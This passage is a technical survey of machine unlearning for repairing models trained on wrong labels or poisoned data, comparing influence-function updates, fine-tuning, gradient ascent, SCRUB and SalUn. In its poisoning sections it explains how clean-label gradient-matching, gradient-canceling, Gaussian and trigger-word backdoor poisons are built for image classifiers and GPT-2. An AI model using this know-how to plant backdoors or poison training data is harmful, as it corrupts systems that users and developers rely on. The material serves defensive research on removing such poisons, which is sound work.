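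The proof uses the gradient residual, which is the gradient of the corrected training loss at the updated parameters. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, its only minimum is the retrained model. The residual is zero only there, and a small residual means that the updated model is close to the retrained one. In the ten-label example with squared loss, the residual is 0 after correction and −0.05 after deletion.

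The second-order certificate requires:

- a loss that is twice differentiable and strongly convex, with a penalty on the squared size of the parameters
- inputs scaled to a length of at most 1
- gradients and a Hessian that change smoothly, with known limits on how fast
- an original model at the exact minimum of its training loss.

Logistic regression, a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss, can meet these conditions. Deep networks generally cannot.

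Even a small residual could reveal that the developer updated the model instead of retraining it. To hide this, the developer adds a random term to the loss during the original training, which shifts the minimum by a random amount. If the shift is large compared with the residual, an observer cannot tell which procedure produced the parameters. The noise scale is the bound on the residual multiplied by √(2 ln(1.5/δ))/ε. Warnecke and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, which makes the noise scale about 32 times the bound.

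The theorem that bounds the residual is stated only for changes to input features, not labels. A bounded residual leads to a certificate for any kind of change, so bounding the residual of a label correction would be enough to certify it. This looks straightforward for logistic regression, because flipping a label changes that example's gradient by exactly its input vector, which has a length of at most 1. The certified experiments also changed features, such as personal names in a spam filter. Accuracy with the second-order update stayed close to that of retraining for up to about 60 changed features, then fell sharply on the datasets with thousands of features because of the noise.

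*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) shows that deletion can require much less noise when the loss on the retained data is more curved than in the worst case. Doubling the curvature cuts the required noise to one eighth. But a developer who only wants correct predictions can leave the noise out.

### The label experiments

Warnecke and colleagues tested label correction on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network of 1.8 million parameters, which reached 87% accuracy on clean data. They swapped the labels of randomly selected images between pairs of classes, such as cat and truck, which lowered accuracy by 10% on average. The repair methods received every swapped image with its true label, so the identified fraction was 1. The updates processed these images in batches of 512 and changed only the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

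With 2,500 wrong labels, both updates brought accuracy on new images close to its original level, but neither removed the damage completely. Accuracy recovered less as the number of wrong labels grew, and with 10,000, a fifth of the training set, no method repaired the model adequately. Sharding trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains those whose part contains bad examples. Its accuracy did not depend on the number of wrong labels, but it was the lowest of any method.

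The first-order update took about 10 seconds, the second-order update 20.8 seconds, and retraining more than 15 minutes. In another test with 5,000 wrong labels, the researchers enlarged the network to 42 million parameters. Accuracy after repair stayed about the same, and run time grew roughly in proportion to the network's size.

These results don't show that the repair has to use influence functions, because one epoch of ordinary training on the corrected data also took about 10 seconds and came close to the original accuracy for 2,500 wrong labels. Warnecke and colleagues recommend either this training or the first-order update. The experiment shows that a fast repair works for a moderate number of known label errors, but it gives no evidence about errors outside the forget set.

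The methods differ more clearly in their language experiment. They trained a text-generating network with 3.3 million parameters on *Alice in Wonderland* after inserting many copies of a sentence containing a made-up telephone number. The network predicts each character from the ones before it, so the characters are both inputs and labels. To remove the number, the researchers replaced its digits with phrases from the book and applied the updates. They measured exposure, which compares how likely the network is to generate the number with how likely it is to generate other sequences of the same length. Average exposure was between 43 and 109 before the repair, depending on the number's length, and close to zero after either update. One epoch of ordinary training left it between 31 and 57.

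The first-order update was about a thousand times faster than retraining, and the second-order update was 28 times faster, even though it ran on a slower processor. Accuracy began to fall as more characters were changed. Because the replacement phrases were arbitrary, this experiment tests whether the update removes the number, not whether it restores a true label.

### Large groups of wrong labels

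The derivation assumes that the parameters move in a straight line as the labels change, an assumption that becomes less accurate as more labels change. Suppose 100 labels should include 90 ones, but 40 of the ones are recorded as zeros. Training then gives a predicted probability of 0.5 for a one. With cross-entropy loss, one correction update raises it to 0.83, well short of the correct 0.9. Computing a new gradient and Hessian at that point and updating again gives 0.89. The formula can therefore still work in several steps, but each step adds computation.

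*Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* bounds the loss in quality from deletion, and the bound includes the term (m/(n − m))², where m is the number of deleted examples and n is the total. Deleting 10% of the data makes this term about 120 times larger than deleting 1% does. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) finds that deletion takes few steps when the deleted share is small or when the model trained on all the data already predicts the deleted examples well. A model too simple to memorize its wrong labels predicts them badly, so a developer removing bad data from such a model can probably rely only on the deleted share being small.

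Splitting a large correction into parts also helps. When Warnecke and colleagues divided a change of 100 features into ten updates, the residual fell substantially on some datasets, but accuracy improved only slightly. The second-order version took ten times as long because it needed a new Hessian for each update. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies long series of deletions and distinguishes developers who are allowed to keep an unpublished, noise-free copy of the model from those who have to start each update from the published, noisy one. A developer who is only correcting labels can keep the noise-free copy.

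### The cost of the Hessian

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, or about 3.2 trillion for the 1.8-million-parameter network. Inverting the Hessian takes time proportional to p³, which can be too slow even for small models. In Warnecke and colleagues' tests, the second-order update was faster than retraining for a malware classifier with 2,081 features (0.63 seconds against 6.82) but slower for a spam filter with 4,902 features (5.42 seconds against 1.52).

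For larger models, developers avoid building the table. They can compute the product of the Hessian and any vector at about the cost of a gradient, and then approximate H<sup>−1</sup>v by repeating

r<sub>new</sub> = v + r − (H/s) · r

starting from r = v, where s is a scale large enough to make the process converge. The final r, divided by s, is the answer. In the ten-label example, v is −1 and H is 10. With s = 20, r goes from −1 to −1.5, −1.75 and −1.875 and approaches −2. Dividing by 20 gives −0.1, and subtracting this from 0.5 gives 0.6. Stopping after three rounds would give 0.594. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, deep networks often need thousands of rounds.

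### Why deep networks are harder

A deep network's loss is not convex, and developers often stop training before reaching a minimum. The Hessian may then have zero or negative curvature in some directions. Zero curvature means that H<sup>−1</sup> does not exist, and negative curvature makes the update move the wrong way along that direction. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes its use in deletion updates for non-convex models. Damping also shortens the step, so a damping of 2 in the ten-label example would divide by 12 and move the estimate only to 0.583.

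Memorization makes deletion especially difficult. Once a network labels a mislabeled cat "dog" with near certainty, the loss gradient for that label is close to zero, so the deletion update has little gradient to use, and damping shrinks the update further. The gradient for "cat" is still large, which is a reason to expect correction to work better than deletion when the true label is known, but not proof that it does. Experiments comparing the two appear under "Relabeling or deleting the identified examples".

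Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, removed single training examples and compared the predicted change in test loss with the change after retraining. The two matched well for logistic regression and poorly for neural networks. They traced the mismatch to five sources:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the estimate describes a restart from the existing ones.
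- Damping keeps the parameters near their old values.
- The original training had not reached a minimum.
- The estimate replaces a curved path with a straight line.
- The solver for H<sup>−1</sup>v is inexact.

The first three caused most of the mismatch. For most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller than these.

Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates accurately predict a different outcome, the one a developer would get by removing an example while keeping the network's other predictions close to what they were. This difference matters more for privacy deletion than for correction. In a correction, staying close to the old predictions helps preserve accuracy on the retained data, but it may limit the repair when the wrong labels affect many inputs.

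Recent work mostly confirms the difficulty. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) again identifies the starting point and incomplete training as large sources of error, and notes that estimates for groups assume that the effects of single examples add up. Zhu and Cangelosi tested this assumption by training models on each of 100 random halves of the training data and comparing their outputs with those predicted by summing influence scores. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.50 for a small network on handwritten digits and 0.43 for a larger one on food photographs. Estimates this rough can help rank examples for inspection but are a weak basis for setting millions of parameters in one step.

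Some researchers therefore simplify the calculation. *IMU* (2025) limits it to the network's classifier, much as Warnecke and colleagues changed only the last layers. *Distill on a Diet* (2026) credits Ye and others with an influence estimate that is more stable for networks whose validation loss is flat around the trained parameters and that needs only a simple approximation of the curvature. The estimate would still need testing as a way to correct labels. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, concludes that methods certified for convex losses scale poorly to deep networks because their assumptions no longer hold.

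### Starting from the failures

All these updates need a list of bad examples. A developer may instead have a set of inputs that the model gets wrong and no idea which training data caused the errors. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, first identify the responsible examples and then erase them. They treat the model as a posterior, a probability distribution over parameters given the training data. If D is the training data and C the group of harmful examples, Bayes' rule gives

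p(θ | D without C) ∝ p(θ | D) / p(C | θ)

so erasing examples means dividing by the probability that the model assigns to their labels. In the ten-label example, with no prior preference for any θ, the posterior is proportional to θ⁵(1 − θ)⁵. Dividing by (1 − θ), the probability of the wrong zero, gives θ⁵(1 − θ)⁴, which peaks at 5/9, the result of exact deletion. Multiplying by θ as well, to add the missing one, moves the peak to 0.6. Tanno and colleagues only delete, so their method does not include this last step.

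To find C, they train the model briefly on the failures with their true labels and check which training labels become less likely. For example, if the model gives a cat mislabeled "dog" a "dog" probability of 0.9 before this training and 0.3 after it, the example's score is ln(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.1. A positive score marks the example as harmful. In principle, they could instead delete each group of training examples and see whether the failures improve, but there are far too many groups.

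Exact posteriors can't be computed in practice for neural networks, so Tanno and colleagues adapted elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for teaching a network new tasks without losing old ones. For the deletion step, they lower the probability the network assigns to the harmful labels while penalizing changes to parameters that matter for the rest of the data. The penalty uses a simplified form of the Hessian. The deletion update described earlier takes a single step toward the solution of this optimization problem, while EWC takes many small steps.

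They tested both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with labels swapped between similar classes such as cat and dog. They used half of the misclassified test images to find the causes and the other half to check whether the repair carried over to failures the method had not used. They then deleted the 15% of training examples with the highest scores. On the digits, EWC balanced fixing failures and preserving other predictions considerably better than the one-step update did. On CIFAR-10, they compared EWC with ordinary further training without the deleted examples, which they treated as an upper bound. EWC's best accuracy was 5% higher on the failures and less than 1% lower on the remaining images.

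Finding the causes on CIFAR-10 took 496 seconds with EWC, compared with 996 and 1,322 seconds for two versions of the standard influence function. On the digits, deleting about 1,000 examples repaired more failures than deleting only those with swapped labels, which suggests that wrong labels were not the only cause.

A developer with labeled failures could also skip the search for harmful examples and train directly on the failures. In a preliminary comparison, this fixed more of the held-out failures than further training without the harmful examples, but accuracy on the other test images was lower by 6% on the digits and 21% on CIFAR-10. Combining the two methods gave the best balance between fixing failures and preserving accuracy on other images.

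## Approximate deletion when all the bad data is known

Most methods for deep networks train the existing model a little longer, with an objective designed to undo the effect of the forget set, rather than computing the repaired parameters from a formula. If the developer has found every bad example (α = 1), retraining on the retain set achieves both deletion and correction, and these methods aim to get the same result from a short extra training run. Pawelczyk and colleagues (ICLR 2025) gave eight methods the complete list of poisoned examples, and none of them removed every kind of poison.

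### The update rules

Let L<sub>R</sub>(θ) be the average loss on the retain set, L<sub>F</sub>(θ) the average loss on the forget set, and η the step size.

Fine-tuning on the retain set, also called gradient descent, continues ordinary training without the forget set:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − η · ∇L<sub>R</sub>(θ)

If the forget set is a small share of the data, the loss on the retain set should have a minimum close to the existing parameters, and a few epochs may be enough to reach it. But fine-tuning on the retain set does not directly train the model against the bad labels, so their effect fades only if training on the correct examples changes the same parameters.

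Noisy fine-tuning adds fresh Gaussian noise ξ to every step:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − η · [∇L<sub>R</sub>(θ) + ξ]

In noisy fine-tuning, the noise obscures the original training's effect on the parameters, while continued training on the retain set preserves what the model should know. Differentially private training uses a similar step. Hsu and colleagues list noisy fine-tuning among the methods with a formal guarantee, though the guarantee weakens as the loss becomes less smooth.

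Gradient ascent uses only the forget set and moves uphill on its loss:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ + η · ∇L<sub>F</sub>(θ)

An older version records the parameter updates during the original training and later reverses those that involved the forget set. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a comparison of 23 unlearning methods, reports that this version needed 428 gigabytes of storage on ResNet-18, a common image network. The usual version computes new gradients instead.

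Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent never stops by itself. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies it to poisoned text-summarization models with some typical precautions. The step size is a tenth of that used for fine-tuning, and the run ends after at most 50 steps. Every ten steps, the program checks the model's summaries of 500 clean examples and returns to the previous checkpoint if quality has fallen below 95% of its original level. With these limits, the model lost less than 0.006 on ROUGE-1, a score between 0 and 1 for how many words a summary shares with a reference.

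NegGrad+ combines fine-tuning and gradient ascent, with a weight β between 0 and 1:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − η · [β · ∇L<sub>R</sub>(θ) − (1 − β) · ∇L<sub>F</sub>(θ)]

The ten-label example from the previous section shows how these rules differ. The data has five ones and five zeros, one of the zeros is wrong, and retraining without it gives 5/9, or 0.556. Fine-tuning moves from 0.5 to 0.556 and stays there. Gradient ascent with η = 0.1 first goes to 0.55, which is nearly right, but then overshoots to 0.605. After ten steps it reaches 1.30, although a share cannot exceed 1. NegGrad+ settles at 0.556 if β is 0.999, the value Pawelczyk and colleagues used. With β = 0.9 it settles at 0.625, and with β = 0.5 it never settles.

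SCRUB keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. Let p<sub>old</sub> be the teacher's class probabilities for an example and p<sub>θ</sub> those of the model under repair. SCRUB minimizes

average over the retain set of [KL(p<sub>old</sub> ‖ p<sub>θ</sub>) + ℓ] − average over the forget set of KL(p<sub>old</sub> ‖ p<sub>θ</sub>)

where ℓ is the ordinary loss and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when the two match. The model therefore stays close to the teacher on the retain set and moves away from it on the forget set. At the first step the model and the teacher are identical, so both KL terms have a gradient of zero. The push away from the bad labels starts only after the ordinary loss has moved the model a little.

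Two methods that take less compute change only the last k layers of the network and train on the retain set alone. EU-k resets these layers to random values and retrains them, while CF-k continues training them from their current values. Any damage the bad data did to the earlier layers therefore remains. Pawelczyk and colleagues set k to 3. Their eighth method, selective synaptic dampening, is covered under "Weakening the parameters that carry the fault".

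### Three attacks that leave the labels alone

Interclass confusion and the white-pixel trigger both depend on wrong labels. For their image experiments, Pawelczyk and colleagues instead chose three attacks that alter the images but keep the labels, so a reviewer who checks only labels would miss every poisoned example.

A targeted clean-label attack aims at one particular input. Suppose an attacker wants a certain photo of a truck classified as "bird". The attacker takes 750 training photos of birds, correctly labeled, and changes each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels out of 256. Gradient matching, a technique from Geiping and others, chooses these changes Δ<sub>i</sub> so that learning from the altered birds has the same effect as learning that the truck is a bird. It minimizes

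1 − cos(∇ℓ(truck, "bird"), Σ<sub>i</sub> ∇ℓ(bird<sub>i</sub> + Δ<sub>i</sub>, "bird"))

where cos is the cosine similarity of two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. When the cosine is close to 1, every training step that fits the altered birds also lowers the loss for calling the truck a bird. The affected domain is a single photo, so ordinary test accuracy barely changes. The attack is unreliable: it failed for about 70% of the 100 targets the researchers tried, and they could judge unlearning only on the rest.

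An indiscriminate attack tries to lower accuracy on all inputs. In gradient canceling, the attacker first picks a set of bad parameters, θ<sub>low</sub>, not far from those of a clean model. The attacker then alters the poisoned inputs until the gradients of the clean and poisoned data cancel at θ<sub>low</sub>, by minimizing

½ · ‖g<sub>clean</sub>(θ<sub>low</sub>) + g<sub>poison</sub>(θ<sub>low</sub>)‖²

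When this is zero, training that reaches θ<sub>low</sub> stays there. In a one-number example, ten correct labels average 0.6 and the attacker wants the model to learn 0.8. At 0.8, the ten labels have a combined slope of 10 × 0.8 − 6 = 2. One added value v must contribute a slope of −2 to cancel it, so 0.8 − v = −2 and v = 2.8. The average of all eleven values is then 0.8.

The value 2.8 lies far outside the range of the real labels because one example has to outweigh ten. Pawelczyk and colleagues had the same difficulty, so they put no limit on how much the attacker could change the poisoned images. They concede that such an attack may be unrealistic and use it as a severe test. The attack took about a week to compute for ResNet-18, compared with half an hour for the targeted poisons.

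Pawelczyk and colleagues introduced Gaussian poisoning, which adds independent random noise to some training images and leaves their labels correct. The noise has no pattern to learn, so accuracy hardly changes. The noise is meant to leave a mark that an auditor can look for later.

The researchers adapted their attacks for GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, which they trained on IMDb film reviews to tell positive opinions from negative ones. For trigger poisoning, they used the word "Disney" as the trigger and gave wrong labels to all 355 training reviews that contained it. For the Gaussian attack, they added the noise to the numerical representation of the words, because it cannot be added to text directly.

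### Testing for leftover noise

When creating a Gaussian poison, the auditor draws a noise vector ξ with one independent value per input number, each with mean 0 and variance ε<sub>p</sub>², and stores it. The model trains on x + ξ with the label y. After unlearning, the auditor returns to the clean image x and computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It describes how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The test statistic is

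I = (g · ξ) / (ε<sub>p</sub> · ‖g‖)

where g · ξ is the inner product, the sum of g<sub>i</sub>ξ<sub>i</sub> over all pixels.

If the model never trained on ξ, then g does not depend on ξ and can be treated as fixed. Each term g<sub>i</sub>ξ<sub>i</sub> is then normal with mean 0 and variance g<sub>i</sub>²ε<sub>p</sub>². The terms are independent, so their sum is also normal, with mean 0 and variance ε<sub>p</sub>²‖g‖². Dividing the sum by its standard deviation, ε<sub>p</sub>‖g‖, gives a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) for any image and model.

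Training on x + ξ lowers the model's loss there, so moving from the clean image toward the noisy one should lower the loss, and the statistic I should tend to be negative. In one ResNet-18 run with 750 poisoned images, I averaged −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after noisy fine-tuning, with a standard deviation close to 1 both times. For freshly drawn noise, the average was 0.013.

The auditor can turn this into a membership test by flagging every image with I below −2.33, which happens for 1% of noise vectors the model never trained on. If the average has shifted by μ, the share of poisons flagged is

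true positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 − μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. A shift of 0.346 gives 2.4%, and a shift of 0.234 gives 1.8%. Perfect unlearning would give 1%.

A single image therefore reveals very little. Averaged over 750 poisons, however, the remaining shift of 0.234 has a standard error of about 0.037, which puts it more than six standard errors from zero. The test also needs only one trained model, whereas the strongest membership attacks need hundreds of shadow models. The simple attack based on a loss threshold did no better than chance at low false positive rates, even on the poisoned model before any unlearning, so passing it is not evidence that unlearning worked.

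Later researchers have reused the test with other settings. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports a noise variance of 0.062. Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend 0.32 for CIFAR-10 and describe their noise as visually undetectable, but a variance of 0.32 is a standard deviation of 0.57, which would be obvious on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

The Gaussian test measures deletion. Because the noise does not harm predictions, a developer who only wants correct behaviour has nothing to repair, and can learn little from a failed audit about whether a harmful poison would survive.

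### Results with a tenth of the training compute

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and GPT-2 on the 25,000 IMDb training reviews for 10 epochs. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data, which is 750 to 1,250 images for CIFAR-10. Each unlearning method was given all the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the original training compute, which is ten epochs for ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2. They averaged results over eight runs for images and five for text.

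The table shows results for ResNet-18 after ten epochs of unlearning 750 poisons. The last column is the true positive rate of the Gaussian test at a 1% false positive rate. The paper plots the Gaussian result for SCRUB but doesn't give the number.

| | Indiscriminate poisons: test accuracy | Gaussian poisons: test accuracy | Gaussian poisons: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 81.67% | – | 2.8% |
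| Retraining reference | 89.24% | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 87.71% | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 10% | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 10% | 85% | 2.4% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | – | – |
| CF-k | 71.20% | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| EU-k | 49.90% | 88.8% | 2.6% |

Against the indiscriminate poisons, fine-tuning recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy. Against 1,250 poisons, it raised accuracy from 69.62% to 86.69%, closing 87% of the gap to the reference. CF-k and EU-k made the model worse, probably because the poisons had damaged the earlier layers, which these methods freeze, so the last layers had to learn from distorted features.

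Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The paper's table lists this figure for noisy fine-tuning, gradient ascent and NegGrad+ together, though the caption mentions only the last two. Pawelczyk and colleagues do not explain why noisy fine-tuning would drop to 10% here when it kept 87.3% accuracy in the Gaussian experiment.

The paper's table gives a different retraining reference for each unlearning budget, rising from 87.04% at two epochs to 89.24% at ten, although a model retrained once for the full 100 epochs would have a single accuracy. A ResNet-18 with random starting parameters rarely reaches 87% in two epochs, so these figures probably come from continuing to train an existing model, but the paper does not describe the procedure. In the Gaussian experiments, the retrained models score between 89.9% and 90.6%. Measured against those, fine-tuning falls short by 2 to 4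 points instead of 1.5 to 2.5. Fine-tuning comes close to the reference either way, but the table is not enough to determine exactly how much damage remains.

In Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests, SCRUB partly recovered the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poisons, although they write that it "completely fails" against both targeted and indiscriminate ones. According to their table, it raised accuracy from 81.67% to 85.48% with 750 indiscriminate poisons, about half of the possible gain, and from 69.62% to 84.15% with 1,250, about three quarters. It came second to fine-tuning in both cases. Their verdict may be fair for the targeted poisons.

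No method fully removed the targeted poisons. Fine-tuning, CF-k and EU-k mostly preserved accuracy, but the models still misclassified nearly as many target photos as before. Gradient ascent removed some of the targeted and Gaussian poisons from ResNet-18, but it lowered accuracy by well over 10 percentage points.

Noisy fine-tuning came closest to removing the Gaussian poisons from ResNet-18, and longer runs removed more. The test flagged 2.0% of the poisons after six epochs, 1.7% after eight and 1.5% after ten. The method was less effective on GPT-2. With 2.5% of the reviews poisoned, the test flagged 14.3% of the poisons before unlearning, at a false positive rate of 10%. One epoch of noisy fine-tuning reduced this to 11%, but accuracy dropped to 81.4%, about seven points below retraining. SCRUB lowered accuracy by a similar amount and reduced the flagged share only to 13%. On the version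 of GPT-2 that outputs its verdict as text, EU-k had zero accuracy on the reviews, probably because resetting the last layers destroyed the model's ability to produce language.

*Position* (2026), which argues about how researchers use the word "unlearning" for language models, treats these experiments as a useful standard. A model can avoid repeating a text and still have learned something from it, and poisons are designed to have this kind of indirect effect. The standard is natural for corrective repair anyway, since the indirect effect is the fault being repaired.

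### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose that poisons shift the model further than ordinary data does, so a method with a small compute budget cannot fully reverse the shift. They tested this with logistic regression on image features from a ResNet-18 trained on clean data. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so the distance between models trained with and without certain data is well defined. Removing 384 poisoned examples moved the solution much further than removing 384 random clean ones, for both targeted and indiscriminate poisons.

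They also propose that the poisons shift the model in a direction that clean examples cannot affect. A linear model with two inputs shows why this could happen. Its prediction is w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, and with squared loss the gradient for w<sub>2</sub> is the prediction error times x<sub>2</sub>. If x<sub>2</sub> is zero in every clean example, that gradient is always zero, so fine-tuning on clean data never changes w<sub>2</sub>, however wrong the poison has made it. Any input with a nonzero x<sub>2</sub> still gets a wrong prediction.

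Training usually also includes weight decay, which shrinks every parameter, including w<sub>2</sub>, slightly at each step. At the settings in these experiments (a step size of 0.001, a decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9), a few thousand steps would shrink w<sub>2</sub> by only a few percent.

To test the idea, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial examples with 1,000 input numbers each, of which only the first 50 varied much. Half of the labels followed one rule and half another. They created 1,000 poisons by gradient canceling and fitted a linear regression. The gradients from clean examples were nearly perpendicular to the shift needed to undo the poisons. For comparison, they removed 3,200 clean examples that followed the second rule, enough to shift the model equally far, and found that the clean gradients were not perpendicular to that shift.

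This design makes a perpendicular shift easy to produce. The clean examples vary little along 950 of the 1,000 input directions, so the attacker has many directions in which to shift data away from them, while the examples in the comparison differ from the rest only within the first 50. Images also vary little in many directions, so the result may apply to them, but the experiment does not show this.

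The deep-network results only partly fit the explanation that clean gradients cannot undo the effect of gradient canceling. If that were so, fine-tuning should have failed against the indiscriminate poisons, but it recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy. The explanation fits the targeted poisons better, because fine-tuning left them in place, but Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it only on indiscriminate poisons. They tested neither explanation on Gaussian poisons.

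If the explanation based on distance is right, more training should help. Fine-tuning against 750 indiscriminate poisons reached 83.67% after two epochs, 86.81% after six and 87.71% after ten, and was still improving when it hit the compute limit. EU-k, however, gained nothing from extra epochs in the Gaussian experiment. The researchers consider 10% of training compute a generous limit because even that is expensive for a large model. A developer with a small network who can use 30% would get a better repair from some of these methods, but how much better is unknown.

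Later work by Hsu and colleagues bears on these explanations. They ran the same eight methods on clean data, removing half of one CIFAR-10 class (2,500 correctly labeled airplane photos). The retrained model misclassified 9.5% of the removed photos. The old model still classified all of them correctly after fine-tuning or CF-k, and misclassified only 1.1% after EU-k. A membership attack missed 22.5% of the photos with the retrained model but only 0.1% after fine-tuning. Much of the trouble with fine-tuning is therefore not specific to poisons, because once a model fits an example, further training on other data does little to make it forget.

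Poisons appear to be harder for methods that use the forget set. In the experiment by Hsu and colleagues, NegGrad+ and SCRUB kept about 92% test accuracy, within 1.3 points of retraining, and their errors on the removed photos were 14.0% and 12.5%, not far above the retrained model's. With the indiscriminate poisons, NegGrad+ collapsed. The two studies differ in their forget sets and settings, so the comparison is only suggestive. Much of the collapse may have occurred because the indiscriminate poisons had no limit on their pixel changes. Such extreme inputs can produce very large gradients, which NegGrad+ follows to increase the loss on the poisons.

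Theoretical results also suggest that unusual data takes more computation to remove. Hsu and colleagues cite Marchant and others, who found that an attacker can craft inputs that make unlearning take much more computation, and Allouah and others, who found similar behaviour for examples unlike the rest of the data.

Evidence about perpendicular gradients in deep networks is more limited. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) studies "unlearnable" images, which their owners alter slightly so that a model trained on them learns nothing useful. After ten epochs of training on such images, the gradients from altered and clean versions were nearly perpendicular for every alteration method tested. But in a network with millions of parameters, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The study also did not test unlearning, so it does not show whether clean data could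 reverse the shift the altered images caused.

### Swapped labels and simple triggers

The attacks in these experiments are harder to undo than the ones a developer is most likely to face. In *MUBox*, Li and colleagues tested the removal of swapped labels and a simple trigger, again with every bad example known. They used a ResNet-18 that scored 93.24% on CIFAR-10 when trained on clean data.

The swapped-label test paired up the ten classes and exchanged labels within each pair, for 2,500 or 5,000 images in total. The two measures were test accuracy and how often the repaired model still gave those images their wrong labels. With 2,500 wrong labels, the first-order and second-order updates of Warnecke and colleagues restored test accuracy, but the model still reproduced most of the wrong labels on the training images. This is a success by the corrective standard, which concerns new inputs.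 SCRUB reduced both the accuracy loss and the number of wrong labels reproduced, and so did Unrolling, which took about 4% as long as retraining in the study's timing test.

The ranking of the methods changed when the number of wrong labels doubled from 2,500 to 5,000. With 5,000, the two updates from Warnecke and colleagues also reduced the memorized labels. Fine-tuning with a penalty that drives small parameters to zero gave the best balance, although with 2,500 it had restored accuracy but left the wrong labels memorized. Another method restored accuracy with 2,500 wrong labels but not with 5,000. The section "Relabeling or deleting the identified examples" describes experiments with fine-tuning on ordinary label noise in more detail.

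To create the trigger, Li and colleagues added a 4 × 4 patch to the bottom right corner of 5,000 images and labeled them all "airplane". Most of the methods removed the trigger's effect and kept their clean accuracy. After a successful repair, the model labeled about 10% of the triggered test images "airplane", which is the share of real airplanes. Of the five methods that failed, MSG, CT, NIU and FCS were entries in the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition. Models treated with MSG, CT or NIU kept following the trigger, although NIU had been one of the better methods for 2,500 swapped labels. FCS, which had been among the best on swapped labels, kept its clean accuracy but still labeled 35% of triggered images "airplane". The fifth method, L-CODEC, produced a model that labeled every image "airplane", so its clean accuracy was only 10%.

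Li and colleagues ran each method with the settings from its original paper, without tuning them for this task, so some of these failures may reflect poor settings. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole contrast with the experiments of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who tried many settings for selective synaptic dampening without success. That method removed the patch here and had partly removed white-pixel triggers in earlier work by Goel and colleagues. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial. A patch with a fixed wrong label gives every bad example the same visible pattern, and clean images of the same objects contradict that label. In a targeted attack, the altered birds are correctly labeled, and no clean example in the retain set contradicts what the model learns from them about one particular truck.

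## Relabeling or deleting the identified examples

An ordinary label error, such as a cat photo labeled "dog", conflicts with much of the remaining training data (the retain set). A developer who finds such a photo can drop it and fine-tune on the retain set, push the model away from the recorded label, train on the photo with a random label, or train on it with the correct label. Using the correct label requires someone to decide what the photo shows. The other three options require only the list of bad examples.

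### What each action teaches

Suppose a ten-class model has memorized the photo and gives it a probability of 0.98 for "dog", 0.01 for "cat" and 0.00125 for each of the other eight classes. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each class. With cross-entropy loss, a training step pushes the labeled class's score up in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and pushes every other score down in proportion to that class's probability. Gradient ascent reverses these directions. The table shows the resulting push on each score.

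| | "dog" | "cat" | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the photo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push away from "dog" | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Random label (average over all ten) | −0.88 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Correct label | −0.98 | +0.99 | −0.001 |

Dropping the photo teaches the model nothing about it, so any repair has to come from the other cats.

Because the model has memorized the label, pushing it away from "dog" has almost no effect at first. The small push raises the other classes in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model returns to the right answer only if "cat" was already the second most probable class. With two classes, as in the tissue images, the right answer is always second.

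Training on random labels produces large gradients from the first step, but they don't favor any particular class. If a new label is drawn at every pass, the loss is lowest when the model assigns equal probability to all ten classes. If each example keeps the first label drawn, that label is wrong nine times in ten, and the model would memorize the new errors if trained long enough. Random relabeling is therefore useful only for a short period, to break the old association while training on the retain set teaches the correct ones.

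Training on the correct label lowers the model's score for "dog" just as much, and it raises only the score for "cat". Relabeled examples can also supply evidence that the retain set lacks. For example, a frog image with the white pixels and the label "frog" can teach the model that the pixels don't matter, which it can't learn from ordinary frog images.

### SalUn: random labels for half of the parameters

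Random labels can damage a model because they change every parameter, including those that have little to do with the forget set. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, limit the damage by freezing half of the network. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set with its recorded labels, at the original parameters.
2. Build a mask m that is 1 for each parameter whose gradient is at least as large as the median, ignoring signs, and 0 for the rest.
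3. Give each forget-set example a random label different from the recorded one, and train on these examples together with the retain set.

Each training step is

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − η · m ⊙ ∇[L<sub>random</sub>(θ) + λ · L<sub>R</sub>(θ)]
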